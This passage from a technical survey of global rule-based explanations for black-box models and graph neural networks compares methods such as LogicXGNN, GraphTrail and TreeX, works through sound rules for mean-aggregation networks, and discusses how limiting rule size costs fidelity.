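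$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{f(G)}\, \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G) = f(G)]}{\sum_G w_{f(G)}}.$$

For GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, a condition holds only if the subgraph shown to the user occurs in $G$. For LogicXGNN, it also holds if part of $G$ has the right shape and satisfies the predicate's grounding rule. A graph counts as an error if the rules for both classes are true or if neither is. The weights stop the more common class from dominating the score. When they make both classes count equally, a constant answer scores 50%, which is also GraphTrail's score on BBBP.

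The next table gives each method's fidelity, averaged over three runs, on its internal concepts ("before") and after grounding. NCI1 is a set of molecules labelled by anticancer activity, and the graphs in IMDB show which actors appeared together.

| Data | GLGExplainer, before | GLGExplainer, after | GraphTrail, before | GraphTrail, after | LogicXGNN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5% | 31.1% | 84.7% | 79.8% | 82.7% |
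| BBBP | 52.5% | no rules | 97.2% | 50.0% | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 62.2% | 39.0% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| NCI1 | 58.1% | 9.6% | 68.7% | 60.0% | 73.8% |
| IMDB | 53.5% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 35.4% | 74.2% |

After grounding, LogicXGNN has the highest fidelity on every data set. On Mutagenicity, NCI1 and IMDB, it is also five to eight points ahead of GraphTrail's figures before grounding, so its advantage there does not depend on GraphTrail's faulty pictures. On BBBP, its advantage does depend on them, because GraphTrail's rules before grounding agree with the network more often than LogicXGNN's. Those rules use trees that also describe the input, so a person could check them directly on a molecule, but they would be harder to draw because neighbourhoods of different shapes can have the same tree.

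The comparison with GLGExplainer is weaker. GLGExplainer can score far below 50% because a graph that matches none of its rules counts as an error, whereas GraphTrail has rules for only one class and puts every other graph in the second class. The reproduction of GLGExplainer also performs much worse than the original. Azzolin and colleagues' formulas matched the true labels of 98% of the graphs in BAMultiShapes and 83% in Mutagenicity, while the reproduced formulas agree with their network on 57.5% and 62.2%, even before grounding. Geng and colleagues had to add a missing part of the program, and they report that its results depend heavily on the random seed.

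LogicXGNN was also faster than GraphTrail, taking between 20 and 610 seconds on these data sets, while GraphTrail took between about 1,100 and 24,000. The difference from GLGExplainer was sometimes small. On Mutagenicity, for example, LogicXGNN took 610 seconds and GLGExplainer took 730.

### Coverage, validity and stability

Geng and colleagues add three measures of the explanations themselves. Coverage is the share of a class's molecules that the rules classify correctly if only valid subgraphs count. Validity is the share of subgraphs that occur in real molecules from the data set. Stability is the number of subgraphs found in all three runs, divided by the largest number found in any one run.

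| Measure | Data | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, class 0 | Mutagenicity | 6.1% | 0.0% | 80.1% |
| Coverage, class 1 | Mutagenicity | 75.0% | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| Coverage, class 0 | BBBP | no rules | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Coverage, class 1 | BBBP | no rules | 0.0% | 98.2% |
| Validity | Mutagenicity | 100% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Validity | BBBP | no rules | 0.0% | 100% |
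| Stability | Mutagenicity | 40.0% | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| Stability | BBBP | no rules | 20.0% | 60.0% |

LogicXGNN's rules miss more than half of the molecules in class 0 of BBBP. Their coverage averages 73% when both classes are weighted equally, which is hard to reconcile with a fidelity of 85.3% unless the two measures use different labels or weights. On Mutagenicity, the same average is 81.3%, almost equal to the fidelity.

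GLGExplainer and LogicXGNN both cut their subgraphs out of real graphs, so a validity of 100% is to be expected. Validity also doesn't measure fidelity, which was only 39% for GLGExplainer on Mutagenicity. Stability is harder to interpret because each run trains a new network, and the explanations should differ if the networks do. LogicXGNN is deterministic, so the changes in its subgraphs come from the networks.

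### Tree depth

A decision tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d$ paths, so its depth limits how many rules a user has to read. Geng and colleagues report that shallow trees already have fairly high fidelity, and that users can choose how much complexity to accept. Their main results are the best over several depths, but the molecule rules they print for comparison with the other methods come from trees of depth 2. The 85.3% for BBBP may therefore not be the fidelity of the printed rules. If the researchers chose the depth by its test results, the main figures are also slightly too high.

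Greater depth makes the rules for BAMultiShapes harder to read. The dataset consists of random graphs with up to three added shapes: a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of these shapes. At depth 5, the printed tree has ten different clauses for class 0 and eight for class 1.

Geng and colleagues interpret one of these clauses, which uses $p_{280}$ and $p_{113}$, as "a wheel and a grid". In the printed tree, however, that branch assigns class 1 whether or not $p_{113}$ is true, so this predicate has no effect on the prediction. They report that the complete rule appears at depth 10, but they give the target rule as "any two of the three shapes", which omits the exception that graphs with all three belong to class 0.

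Some of this clutter is easy to remove. The depth-3 rules for BBBP include six clauses for class 0, but two pairs of them differ only in a predicate that doesn't affect the result, so four clauses are enough. One of the two clauses for class 1 requires only that the molecule have none of $p_{38}$, $p_5$ and $p_{31}$. CRMs can't express a reason of this kind. The clause is still hard to use because each predicate stands for a neighbourhood of one exact shape, so a molecule can lack $p_{38}$ and yet contain a group that a chemist would consider nearly the same.

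The grounding rules are more specific than a single example. For the predicate $p_{36}$, the user sees a pattern of atoms and bonds with two alternative sets of conditions. In the first, one marked position is an oxygen atom and at least one of four marked bonds joins carbon to oxygen. In the second, that position is not oxygen, at least two of the four bonds join carbon to oxygen, and none joins carbon to nitrogen. The user also sees the five most common matching subgraphs and the share of cases in which each occurs.

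### Large social networks

Geng and colleagues also tested LogicXGNN on three much larger collections of graphs, on which GLGExplainer and GraphTrail did not finish within 12 hours. Data-grounded fidelity was 87.4% for Reddit discussions, 65.0% for groups of GitHub users and 59.7% for groups of Twitch users. In the separate record of the Twitch runs, the figures are lower, between 55.0% and 57.8%. Always predicting the same class would score 50% if both classes count equally, so the Twitch rules capture very little of the network's behaviour.

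Matching neighbourhoods by their exact shape is probably part of the problem. An atom has only a few neighbours, so the same neighbourhoods occur in many molecules. Twitch graphs have between 14 and 452 members, and some are very densely connected, so two people in different graphs are much less likely to have neighbourhoods of exactly the same shape. Most predicates are then false for a new graph, and the tree has to classify it mainly by which neighbourhoods are missing.

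High fidelity figures need the same caution. With two other types of network, LogicXGNN's fidelity on BAMultiShapes is 100%, but both networks classify only 47.5% of the graphs correctly. They most likely give every graph the same class. If so, a rule that always predicts that class would also have 100% fidelity.

### Rules from minimal sufficient reasons

LogicXGNN's predicates describe whole neighbourhoods, including parts that may have no influence on the prediction. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) first finds a minimal sufficient reason for each prediction, called an abductive explanation. The networks it explains classify single nodes, such as scientific papers in a citation network, where each paper has a list of the words it contains. These simple networks add up a fixed contribution from every word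 in the paper and in nearby papers.

A set of words is a sufficient reason if the predicted class stays the same whichever other words one deletes. Because the contributions simply add up, this is easy to check. Let $\delta_i$ be word $i$'s contribution to the lead of the predicted class over a rival. In the worst case, someone deletes every helpful word outside the set $S$ and keeps every harmful one, so the lead is

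$$\text{margin}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i).$$

The set is sufficient if this margin is at least zero against every rival class. To find a minimal set, the method starts with all the words and tries removing each in turn, keeping a word only if the set would be insufficient without it.

Here is an invented paper that the network classifies as computer science, with biology as the only rival:

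| Word | Where it occurs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| neural | the paper itself | +3 |
| learning | a cited paper | +2 |
| network | a cited paper | +1 |
| cell | the paper itself | −1.5 |

"Neural" alone is sufficient, because the margin is still $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ after all the other helpful words are removed. "Learning" alone is also sufficient, with a margin of 0.5. Both reasons are minimal, and the order in which the method tries to remove words determines which one the user sees. It returns "learning" if it tries to remove "neural" first, and "neural" if it tries "neural" last.

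To get global rules, Cavalcante and Rocha turn the reasons into predicates such as "the reason includes the word 'neural' in the paper itself" or "in a paper one step away". A decision tree limited to depth 12 then learns from these predicates to predict the class that the graph neural network assigns. They ran LogicXGNN on the same neural networks with the same depth limit. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are citation graphs, and BAShapes is an artificial graph.

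| Data | Fidelity, minimal reasons | Rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

The new rules' coverage is also more concentrated in a few rules. On Cora, the ten most widely applicable rules cover 79.8% of papers, compared with 34.6% for LogicXGNN's top ten.

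These fidelity figures have a serious weakness because the network's prediction determines which words remain as input to the decision tree. Each reason explains the class that the network has already predicted. If the network had classified the paper in the table as biology, the reason would have been "cell", so the same words would have produced different predicates and the tree could have told the two cases apart. Nobody can apply the rules to a new paper without running the network first. A fairer test would give a second tree every word at each distance and measure how far fidelity falls.

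The guarantee does not carry over to the global rules either. Each reason is provably sufficient for its own node, but the decision tree only generalises from the reasons, and its rules can be wrong. Many reasons are also too long to read. The median is 32 words on Cora and 292 on PubMed, and the longest has 45,288. (A word counts again for each paper in which it occurs.)

### Rebuilding the network's scores from rules

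All the methods so far try to match the network's class. TreeX, which Lu, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction*, describe, also tries to match the scores behind it. In a graph neural network, the step that merges the nodes' numbers into one list is known as the readout, and the part that turns this list into a score for each class is the classifier head $\phi$. TreeX leaves the head unchanged and replaces the readout with rules:

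$$\hat{o}(G) = \phi\Big(\sum_r w_r\, z_r(G)\, e_r\Big).$$

Here $z_r(G)$ measures how strongly rule $r$ holds for graph $G$ and is 0 if the rule does not apply. The vector $e_r$ represents the rule. TreeX computes it from the vectors of the rule's concepts, which are groups of similar subgraphs, and reverses the sign of a concept's vector if the rule requires that concept to be absent. Training sets the weights $w_r$ to bring the scores $\hat{o}(G)$ as close as possible to the network's own.

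Like a CRM, this is a weighted vote, but the user can see more than one clause of it. Removing a rule and recomputing the scores measures the rule's contribution to every class. In Lu and colleagues' tests, removing the most important rules lowered the score of the predicted class and raised the average score of the others. This shows what the rules do in the surrogate, but the original network has no such rules to remove, so the test is informative about the network only to the extent that the two models' scores match. By Lu and colleagues' measure of agreement between class probabilities, the match was 97.2% on the easiest artificial data and 75.5% on NCI1.

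TreeX gave the same class as the network for 89.0% of graphs in BAMultiShapes, 80.4% in Mutagenicity and 74.2% in NCI1. Lu and colleagues compare these figures with LogicXGNN's 82.7%, 81.4% and 73.8% and treat the two measures as equivalent, although TreeX's score, unlike LogicXGNN's, has no class weights. Neither method is clearly better on Mutagenicity, because TreeX's results there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8.4 points.

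### Rules with a proof

Every figure so far measures agreement on a sample of inputs. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, Morris and Horrocks (2025) prove that certain rules agree with a network on every possible input. Their networks predict missing facts in knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as "Anna advises Ben". The rules use the knowledge graph's own relations, so their symbols need no grounding.

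For a set of facts $D$, let $T_r(D)$ be the facts that rule $r$ derives and $T_M(D)$ the facts that network $M$ predicts. The rule is sound for the network if

$$T_r(D) \subseteq T_M(D) \quad \text{for every } D.$$

Whenever a sound rule applies, the network makes the same prediction, even on inputs unlike any in the test data. Soundness does not constrain the network's predictions on inputs where the rule does not apply, so the network may make many predictions that no sound rule explains.

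The proof applies only to networks that average neighbours' messages and use no negative weights on a node's own values or its neighbours' values. Researchers have to keep the weights non-negative during training by setting every negative weight to zero after each step, so the method can't explain an ordinary network that is already trained.

With this restriction, a single test can settle whether a rule is sound. Take the rule

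`assistant_professor(X) ← advisor_of(X,Y)`

and make a data set that contains only two people, a and b, and the fact that a advises b. If the network predicts that a is an assistant professor, the rule is sound. More facts about a or b can only raise the score, since no weight is negative. Adding other advisees can't lower it either, because b has no properties at all and therefore already contributes as little as a neighbour can.

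Averaging severely limits what a sound rule can express. Suppose "a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car" is sound for such a network. If we add $m$ cars with no listed properties to a train that has one short closed car, the rule still applies, so the network must still predict "eastbound". But the short closed car makes up only $1/(m+1)$ of the average. As $m$ grows, the network's output approaches its output for a train with no short closed car. The output is at or above the threshold for "eastbound" for every $m$, so the limit is too. The rule "a train is eastbound if it has a car" must therefore also be sound.

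Morris and Horrocks prove in general that any sound rule built from "and", "or" and "at least $n$ neighbours such that", without "not", follows from simpler sound rules. These simpler rules mention only the object's own properties and whether it has a neighbour of each type, not the neighbours' properties. They also prove that some of these networks have no equivalent set of rules in first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". One such network predicts a property for an object exactly when at least half of the object's neighbours have it.

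The next table gives the drop in accuracy and the number of simple sound rules, both averaged over five networks. LUBM describes simulated universities, and the data sets whose names begin with WN contain relations between word meanings.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, no negative weights | Sound rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUBM | 97.1% | 91.5% | 11.6 |
| WN-hier | 99.5% | 99.8% | 22.6 |
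| WN-sym | 99.4% | 100% | 0.4 |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 86.2% | 71.6% | 53.6 |
| FB237v1 | 68.7% | 71.8% | 136 |
| WN18RRv1 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 0 |
| NELLv1 | 75.2% | 93.4% | 1 |

Accuracy fell on two data sets and rose on the other five. The larger loss, nearly 15 points, was on WN-hier_nmhier, which its designers created partly from rules with exceptions. A network without negative weights is poorly suited to such rules, since another fact about an object can't count against a prediction.

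On WN18RRv1, the restricted networks were 95.5% accurate, but none of the 360,448 candidate rules was sound for any of them. WN-sym contains facts generated from rules of the form "if X is related to Y, then Y is related to X". The networks got every test case right there too, but they had almost no sound rules, because a sound rule for a network of this type can't swap X and Y. Morris and Horrocks note that all of these symmetry rules were sound for earlier networks, which added up messages instead of averaging them.

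Coverage was much better on LUBM. On average, a simple sound rule gave the same fact for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions on the test data. For the rest, Morris and Horrocks prove that one can always construct a sound rule by describing everything within the network's reach, including the exact number of neighbours of each type. These rules had 25 conditions on average, and each may apply to very few objects besides the one it came from.

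Some of the simple rules are absurd. On LUBM, the networks had an average of two sound rules with no conditions, and one of these rules classifies everything as a publication. It counts as explaining every correct prediction that something is a publication, so rules like this account for part of the high coverage. One network's sound rules included the adviser rule above, which classifies everyone who advises anybody as an assistant professor. For another network, a sound rule with the same condition classified them as associate professors.

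## What a readable form costs in agreement

A surrogate of unlimited size could match the black box on every input anyone has tried, simply by listing them. A limit on size makes the surrogate readable, and usually costs agreement. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as a single minimisation. In the first section's notation, it is

$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\; L(T,f,A) + \lambda\,\Omega(T),$$

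where $L$ is the disagreement with the black box $f$ on the region $A$, $\Omega$ is the complexity of the surrogate $T$, and $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of complexity. (The paper suggests measures such as $R^2$ for the first term. These are higher for better surrogates, so one has to reverse their sign.)

The first section compared a 40-rule model that disagrees with the black box on 5% of inputs with a ten-rule model that disagrees on 15%. If $\Omega$ counts rules, their totals are $0.05 + 40\lambda$ and $0.15 + 10\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 1/300$. The longer model has the lower total only if $\lambda$ is smaller than this, meaning that the user is willing to read another rule to gain a third of a percentage point of agreement.

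Penalizing size can lead to a different choice of model than setting a ceiling on it. Suppose a third model has 20 rules and disagrees on 14% of inputs. With a ceiling of 20 rules, it is the best of the three. But with a penalty, it is not the best for any value of $\lambda$, because one of the other two always has a lower total. A builder can avoid choosing between the two methods by reporting the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both size and agreement.

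### What to count

Most studies count rules or conditions. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, also count the number of ranges into which each feature is divided, since "low skin thickness" is easier to judge than "skin thickness below 31". For clauses, there are several more candidates:

| Rule for "eastbound" | Clauses | Body literals | Body variables | Negations |
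|---|---|---|---|---|
| has a short closed car | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| has a short car and a closed car | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| has a short closed car, unless it has a long car | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| `has_short_closed_car(X)`, defined elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rows show the same condition, but the last looks simpler because the background knowledge defines part of it. In the extreme case, a predicate defined as "the network outputs east" would give a surrogate with one literal and perfect fidelity. A fair count of a rule's length has to include the definition of any term the reader doesn't already know. For a chemist, "benzene ring" would add nothing beyond the term itself, because its definition is already familiar.

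Rule counts are hard to compare when the rules use different vocabularies. Cavalcante and Rocha report the average length and coverage of their rules as well as the number. On BAShapes, LogicXGNN matched the fidelity of their rules with fewer rules, but each of its conditions describes the exact shape of a neighbourhood, so its shorter list may be harder to read.

Layout also affects readability. Yuan and colleagues cite a study in which people interpreted separate if-then rules faster and more accurately than an if-then-else list, where each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. Studies of other layouts conflict. One found tables the easiest to use, while another found structured text better than both tables and trees.

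### One pattern in two languages

The clause for "some car is both short and closed" has three literals in its body, however many cars a train has. In a table with separate columns for each of four cars, the same condition needs four alternatives:

$$(s_1 \wedge c_1) \vee (s_2 \wedge c_2) \vee (s_3 \wedge c_3) \vee (s_4 \wedge c_4),$$

where $s_i$ means that car $i$ is short and $c_i$ that it is closed. Trains with ten cars would need ten alternatives. In general, a clause with $v$ body variables can expand into as many as $n^v$ alternatives for an object with $n$ parts. For three atom variables and a molecule of 30 atoms, that is 27,000.

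When the surrogate's size is limited, this difference reduces agreement with the black box. Suppose that each of the four cars independently has a 25% chance of being both short and closed, and that the black box detects exactly whether a train has at least one such car. A single relational clause agrees with it on every train. A surrogate over the table agrees on 75% of trains if it includes two of the four alternatives, and on 89% if it includes three.

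A decision tree that tests one column at a time is larger still. There are 16 kinds of train in which every car has exactly one of the two properties. All are westbound, and a path that establishes this must test the property that each car lacks. These missing properties differ from one kind to the next, so no two kinds can share a path, and the tree needs at least 16 paths for "west" alone.

Clauses take more space than a sum when the black box adds up evidence. The "two of three" rule for Iron Age graves was a small example. A rule that requires at least 11 of 21 yes/no features to be true for the positive class fits on one line as a sum but needs 352,716 clauses. A surrogate that uses a single feature agrees with this rule on only 59% of inputs if the features are independent and each is true half the time.

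Votes over an object's parts can be even harder to express as rules. No fixed list of clauses captures "at least half of the cars are short" for trains of every length, and the same problem arises with Morris and Horrocks's network that responds to half of an object's neighbours. A low fidelity score can therefore mean that the black box computes something simple that the rules express badly.

### Measured trade-offs

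In 2021, Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrated the trade-off on toy problems. A decision tree with seven leaves agreed with one black box on 92% of a grid of points covering the data. In another problem, they sampled points from circles of different sizes around one input and fitted a linear surrogate to each sample. Agreement rose as the circles shrank, but the first feature's weight changed from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones. Someone who accepts a smaller region in return for a simpler surrogate may therefore get an explanation that reverses the global one.

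Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, worked with real data. Their black boxes are random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the class. Every path through a tree is a candidate rule, and an integer program, an optimisation over whole numbers, chooses which to keep. With $z_j = 1$ if it keeps rule $j$ and 0 otherwise, the program is

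$$\max_z\; \mu \sum_j \phi_j z_j - (1-\mu)\sum_j \xi_j z_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j A_{ij} z_j = 1 \text{ for all } i, \quad \sum_j z_j \le \ell.$$

Here $\phi_j$ is higher for rules whose tests recur throughout the forest, $\xi_j$ measures the rule's errors, and $\mu$ balances the two. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if training example $i$ satisfies rule $j$, and every example gets exactly one rule. The maximum number of rules is $\ell$.

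They set $\ell$ to 4 and compared the result with three other methods on 14 data sets. Each forest had 500 trees, with at most two tests on a path.

| Method | Average number of rules | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 3.98 | 89.3% | 80% |
| RuleFit | 3.24 | 90.3% | 79% |
| SIRUS | 3.61 | 94.6% | 80% |
| NodeHarvest | 2.48 | 82.1% | 68% |

Three of the methods matched about 90% or more of the forest's predictions with four rules or fewer, although its trees are shallow and therefore easy to imitate. SIRUS's lead depends partly on how rules are counted, because each of its rules has an "else" part and could count as two. The integer program is also at a disadvantage on fidelity because $\xi_j$ counts errors against the true labels rather than the forest's predictions.

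The rules agreed less with forests that classify time series, such as heart recordings. Across 27 data sets, the rule sets averaged six rules and 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the full forests. Bonasera and Carrizosa don't report fidelity for these data sets, but the ten-point gap means it was at most about 90% on average. On the Symbols data set, accuracy fell from 92% to 61%, so fidelity was at most 69%.

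### Paying with vocabulary

Ramon and colleagues kept the size of the rules fixed and changed the features used in them. Their black boxes were linear models of behaviour and text with up to 190,991 features, such as the films a person has watched. Each surrogate was a decision tree with at most 32 rules of up to five conditions. One version used the original features, and the other used "metafeatures", groups of features that tend to occur together, which a matrix factorisation found automatically. The value of a metafeature is the share of a person's recorded behaviours that belong to the group.

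Metafeatures gave higher fidelity than the original features on eight of nine data sets, with an average gain of 6.05 percentage points. The largest gain was on Flickr, from 63.23% to 83.69%, where the task is to predict which photos attract many comments. The black box puts about 37% of these photos in the positive class, so always predicting the negative class would match it about 63% of the time. The 32 rules built from the original features apparently did no better than that. The exception was a collection of news posts, only 4% of which belong to the positive class, where both kinds of features gave about 96% fidelity.

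Metafeatures may themselves be hard to interpret. The 30 used on Flickr each contain more than 6,000 original features on average. Ramon and colleagues assume that people can interpret such a group from its most important members, but they did not test this with readers. Categories made by experts are easier to understand, but on one set of film data, rules based on them had a fidelity of 71.47%, slightly below the roughly 72% that always giving the same answer would reach.

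Fidelity generally rose with tree depth, as it did when ILASP could use more constraints or LogicXGNN could use a deeper tree. On two data sets fidelity barely changed with depth, so a very short set of rules was almost as faithful as a long one. Using more metafeatures also raised fidelity at first, but it made the explanations less stable, in that trees fitted to different resamples of the same data had fewer features in common.

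### Leaving some cases out

A builder can also keep the rules short and faithful by letting them cover fewer inputs. Yuan and colleagues fit a random forest to the black box's predictions and use as rules the paths that meet the user's minimum fidelity and coverage and maximum length. A greedy search then picks a small set of these rules that covers as many inputs as possible.

In tests on ten data sets with a minimum fidelity of 85%, rules of at most two conditions covered nearly all inputs in most of the two-class problems. About 15 rules were enough for every data set except one. When the minimum fidelity approached 90%, coverage dropped sharply on all ten. A single decision tree needed longer rules for the same coverage, because all its paths must begin with the same test.

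Reports on such a surrogate have to give both fidelity and coverage. Suppose one set of rules covers 60% of inputs and agrees with the black box on 97% of those, while another covers all inputs and agrees on 85%. The first disagrees with the black box on 1.8% of all inputs and gives no class for 40%, whereas the second disagrees on 15%. An auditor looking for reliable statements about the black box may prefer the first, but it gives no explanation to a loan applicant in the uncovered 40%.

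The black box can still classify the uncovered inputs. In *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019), a readable model classifies some inputs and sends the rest to the black box. Transparency is the share of inputs that the readable model handles, from 0 (black box alone) to 1 (readable model alone). *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) points out that this makes the much-disputed trade-off between accuracy and transparency measurable.

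Unlike a surrogate's rules, a hybrid's rules make the predictions for the inputs they handle, so they are the actual reason for those predictions and need not agree with the black box. But the organisation has to replace its classifier with the hybrid, and predictions for the inputs that go to the black box, often the difficult ones, remain unexplained.

### Revising the surrogate after each contradiction

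In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) prioritize agreement over size. They draw on constructive empiricism, Bas van Fraassen's view that a scientific theory must fit everything observed but need not be true about what can't be observed. Their surrogate must agree with the black box on every recorded input, and a documented procedure revises it whenever a new case contradicts it.

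In their example, a neural network assigns abalones, a kind of sea snail, to one of three age classes from seven measurements. For each animal, LIME selects up to three measurements that count most towards the network's prediction. The rules are boxes, which give a range for each selected measurement and a class. A new observation leads to a revision in three situations:

- LIME selects a combination of measurements that has not occurred before. The program creates a first box for it.
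- The animal lies outside all boxes for its combination. The program stretches a box of the right class if this causes no conflict, and otherwise adds a new one.
- The animal lies in a box of the wrong class. The program dissolves the box and distributes its animals among other boxes, old or new.

If two animals have the same values for the selected measurements but different predicted classes, no box can separate them. The program then allows one more measurement per rule and rebuilds everything from the stored observations, so rules get longer only when this is needed to match the classifier's predictions.

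After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had 20 boxes for 16 combinations of measurements, and the limit was still three measurements. Only 187 animals (4.5%) had led to a revision, and the rest fitted the existing boxes. Agreement on recorded cases is perfect by construction. The revision rate is more informative because each animal was new when it arrived.

That figure differs from ordinary fidelity because LIME has to query the network about an animal before anyone can look up its box. With 20 boxes for 16 combinations, at least 12 combinations have just one box, and therefore one class. For these, LIME's choice of measurements already determines the class, so the ranges in the box add little. The method also assumes that the black box never changes. After retraining, the old observations no longer apply to the new model, and the surrogate has to be rebuilt.

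### Demanding exact equality

A surrogate that agrees with the black box on every recorded input may still disagree with it on unseen ones. For random forests, *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives an algorithm that avoids this by finding the smallest single decision tree with exactly the same output as the forest on every possible input. The algorithm needs access to the forest's trees, because queries alone could establish equality only by covering the whole input space.

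The resulting tree has perfect fidelity, but it can be far larger than the forest. A forest of 21 trees, each of which tests its own yes/no feature and votes accordingly, has 42 leaves in total. A single tree has to keep testing features until one side has 11 votes, and different sets of 11 votes need different paths. Even the smallest exact tree therefore has $2 \times 352{,}716 = 705{,}432$ leaves.

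Real forests contain more repetition than this one. In the paper's experiment on six data sets, pruning the exact tree simplified it greatly without making its predictions worse. Much of the exact tree evidently described distinctions that rarely matter for real data. The pruned tree is easier to read, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree with the forest on every input.

### How hard good explanations are to find

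The measured loss of agreement may be larger than readability requires, because the search may have missed a better set of rules of the same size. Vidal and Ferry note that adding a measure of complexity to the learning objective leads to NP-hard problems, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. Choosing the smallest set of rules that covers the data is also NP-hard. Exact search is still often possible in practice. According to Vidal and Ferry, solvers for one common class of such problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. For Bonasera and Carrizosa's problems with four rules, the median running time was about one minute, and the solver took less than a tenth of that.

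Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, prove what is possible for a simpler kind of explanation, a set $K$ of at most $k$ features. Its global relevance is

$$\Pr_{x,\,z}\big[f(x) = f(z)\big],$$

where $x$ is a random input and $z$ is another random input with the same values for the features in $K$. If the relevance is high, knowing these features is usually enough to predict the black box's class.

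The measure also limits the fidelity of every surrogate that uses only the features in $K$. Among inputs with the same values for $K$, let $p$ be the share that the black box puts in the positive class. Two random inputs from this group get different classes with probability $2p(1-p)$. The best surrogate gives the whole group its more common class and is wrong on a share $\min(p, 1-p)$, which lies between $p(1-p)$ and $2p(1-p)$. If the relevance of $K$ is $1-E$, the best surrogate's fidelity therefore lies between $1-E$ and $1-E/2$.

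Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on data sets with yes/no features and calculated the highest relevance that any three or five features could reach:

| Data | Features | Best relevance, 3 features | Best relevance, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 8 | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 67.4% | 75.1% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 13 | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Mushrooms | 20 | 76.5% | 81.7% |
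| Credit | 20 | 75.3% | 78.3% |

For tic-tac-toe, no surrogate that uses only five of the nine features can agree with the network on more than 88% of inputs, whatever the form of its rules. A better search could not raise this limit. The inputs come from a distribution in which all features are independent, so they include impossible boards. The limit for real boards could be higher or lower.

For one fixed input, deciding whether a small set of features with a given relevance exists is NP-hard, even if the classifier is a decision tree. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$, where $d$ is the number of features. Returning all the features already guarantees a factor of $d$, so almost no useful guarantee is possible.

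The global problem is easier. For independent features, Koriche and Bounia give an algorithm that accesses the black box only through queries and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, finds a set whose relevance is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Its running time is polynomial in $d$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ and $(ck/\varepsilon)^k$, where $c$ is the largest number of values a feature can have. The time therefore grows exponentially with the explanation size $k$ but only polynomially with the number of features $d$.

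The algorithm writes the black box as a weighted sum of simple functions that each depend on a few features. The relevance of a feature set $K$ is $(1+W)/2$, where $W$ is the sum of the squared weights of the functions that use only features in $K$. The algorithm estimates the large weights, discards features that have little influence, and tries every set of $k$ remaining features.

The new algorithm finds combinations of features that a greedy search can miss. Suppose a train is eastbound if exactly one of its first two cars is closed, and each car is closed half the time. Knowing about only one car doesn't help predict the direction, so a greedy search, which adds one feature at a time, gains nothing by adding either. In an artificial test built around such a combination, the new algorithm found the right features in all 40 runs. The greedy search got stuck in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed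 three or more features.

On the five data sets in the table, the new algorithm found the best set in 138 of 150 runs, compared with 110 for the greedy search. When the greedy search missed the best set, the relevance of the set it chose was at most 1.8 percentage points lower. The greedy search took less than a second, while the new algorithm took between four and 41 minutes for five features. The new algorithm's formal guarantee was also weak in these experiments, because $\varepsilon$ was 0.35 and relevance can never fall below 0.5.

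Such an explanation names the features that matter without stating which values lead to which class. Listing the class for each combination of five yes/no features can take 32 rules, as many as Ramon and colleagues allowed. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of features, so it does not cover the search for clauses about objects with any number of parts.

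## What a clause that agrees with the black box does and does not show

A clause can give the same class as the black box on every test input even if the black box does not use that clause, because fidelity compares only outputs. The CRM's predictions about chess positions were all correct even though many of its reasons were wrong, and a surrogate can likewise match a black box for the wrong reasons.

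### Two properties that always occur together

Suppose that in all the available trains, every short car is closed and every long car is open. The black box calls a train eastbound if it has a closed car. Three clauses reproduce all of its predictions:

```
eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), closed(Y)
eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y)
eastbound(X) ← has_car(X,Y), short(Y), closed(Y)
```

Each has a fidelity of 1, but only the first names the property that the black box responds to. More trains of the same kind can't reveal this, however many there are. The builder needs trains in which length and roof type come apart, like the last two here:

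| Cars | "Closed" clause | "Short" clause | "Short and closed" clause | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short closed, long open | east | east | east | east |
| long open, long open | west | west | west | west |
| short open, long open | west | east | west | west |
| long closed, long open | east | west | west | east |

The third train rules out the "short" clause, and the fourth also rules out the "short and closed" clause. An input can be used to choose between clauses only if they classify it differently, so the builder has to think of the alternatives first.

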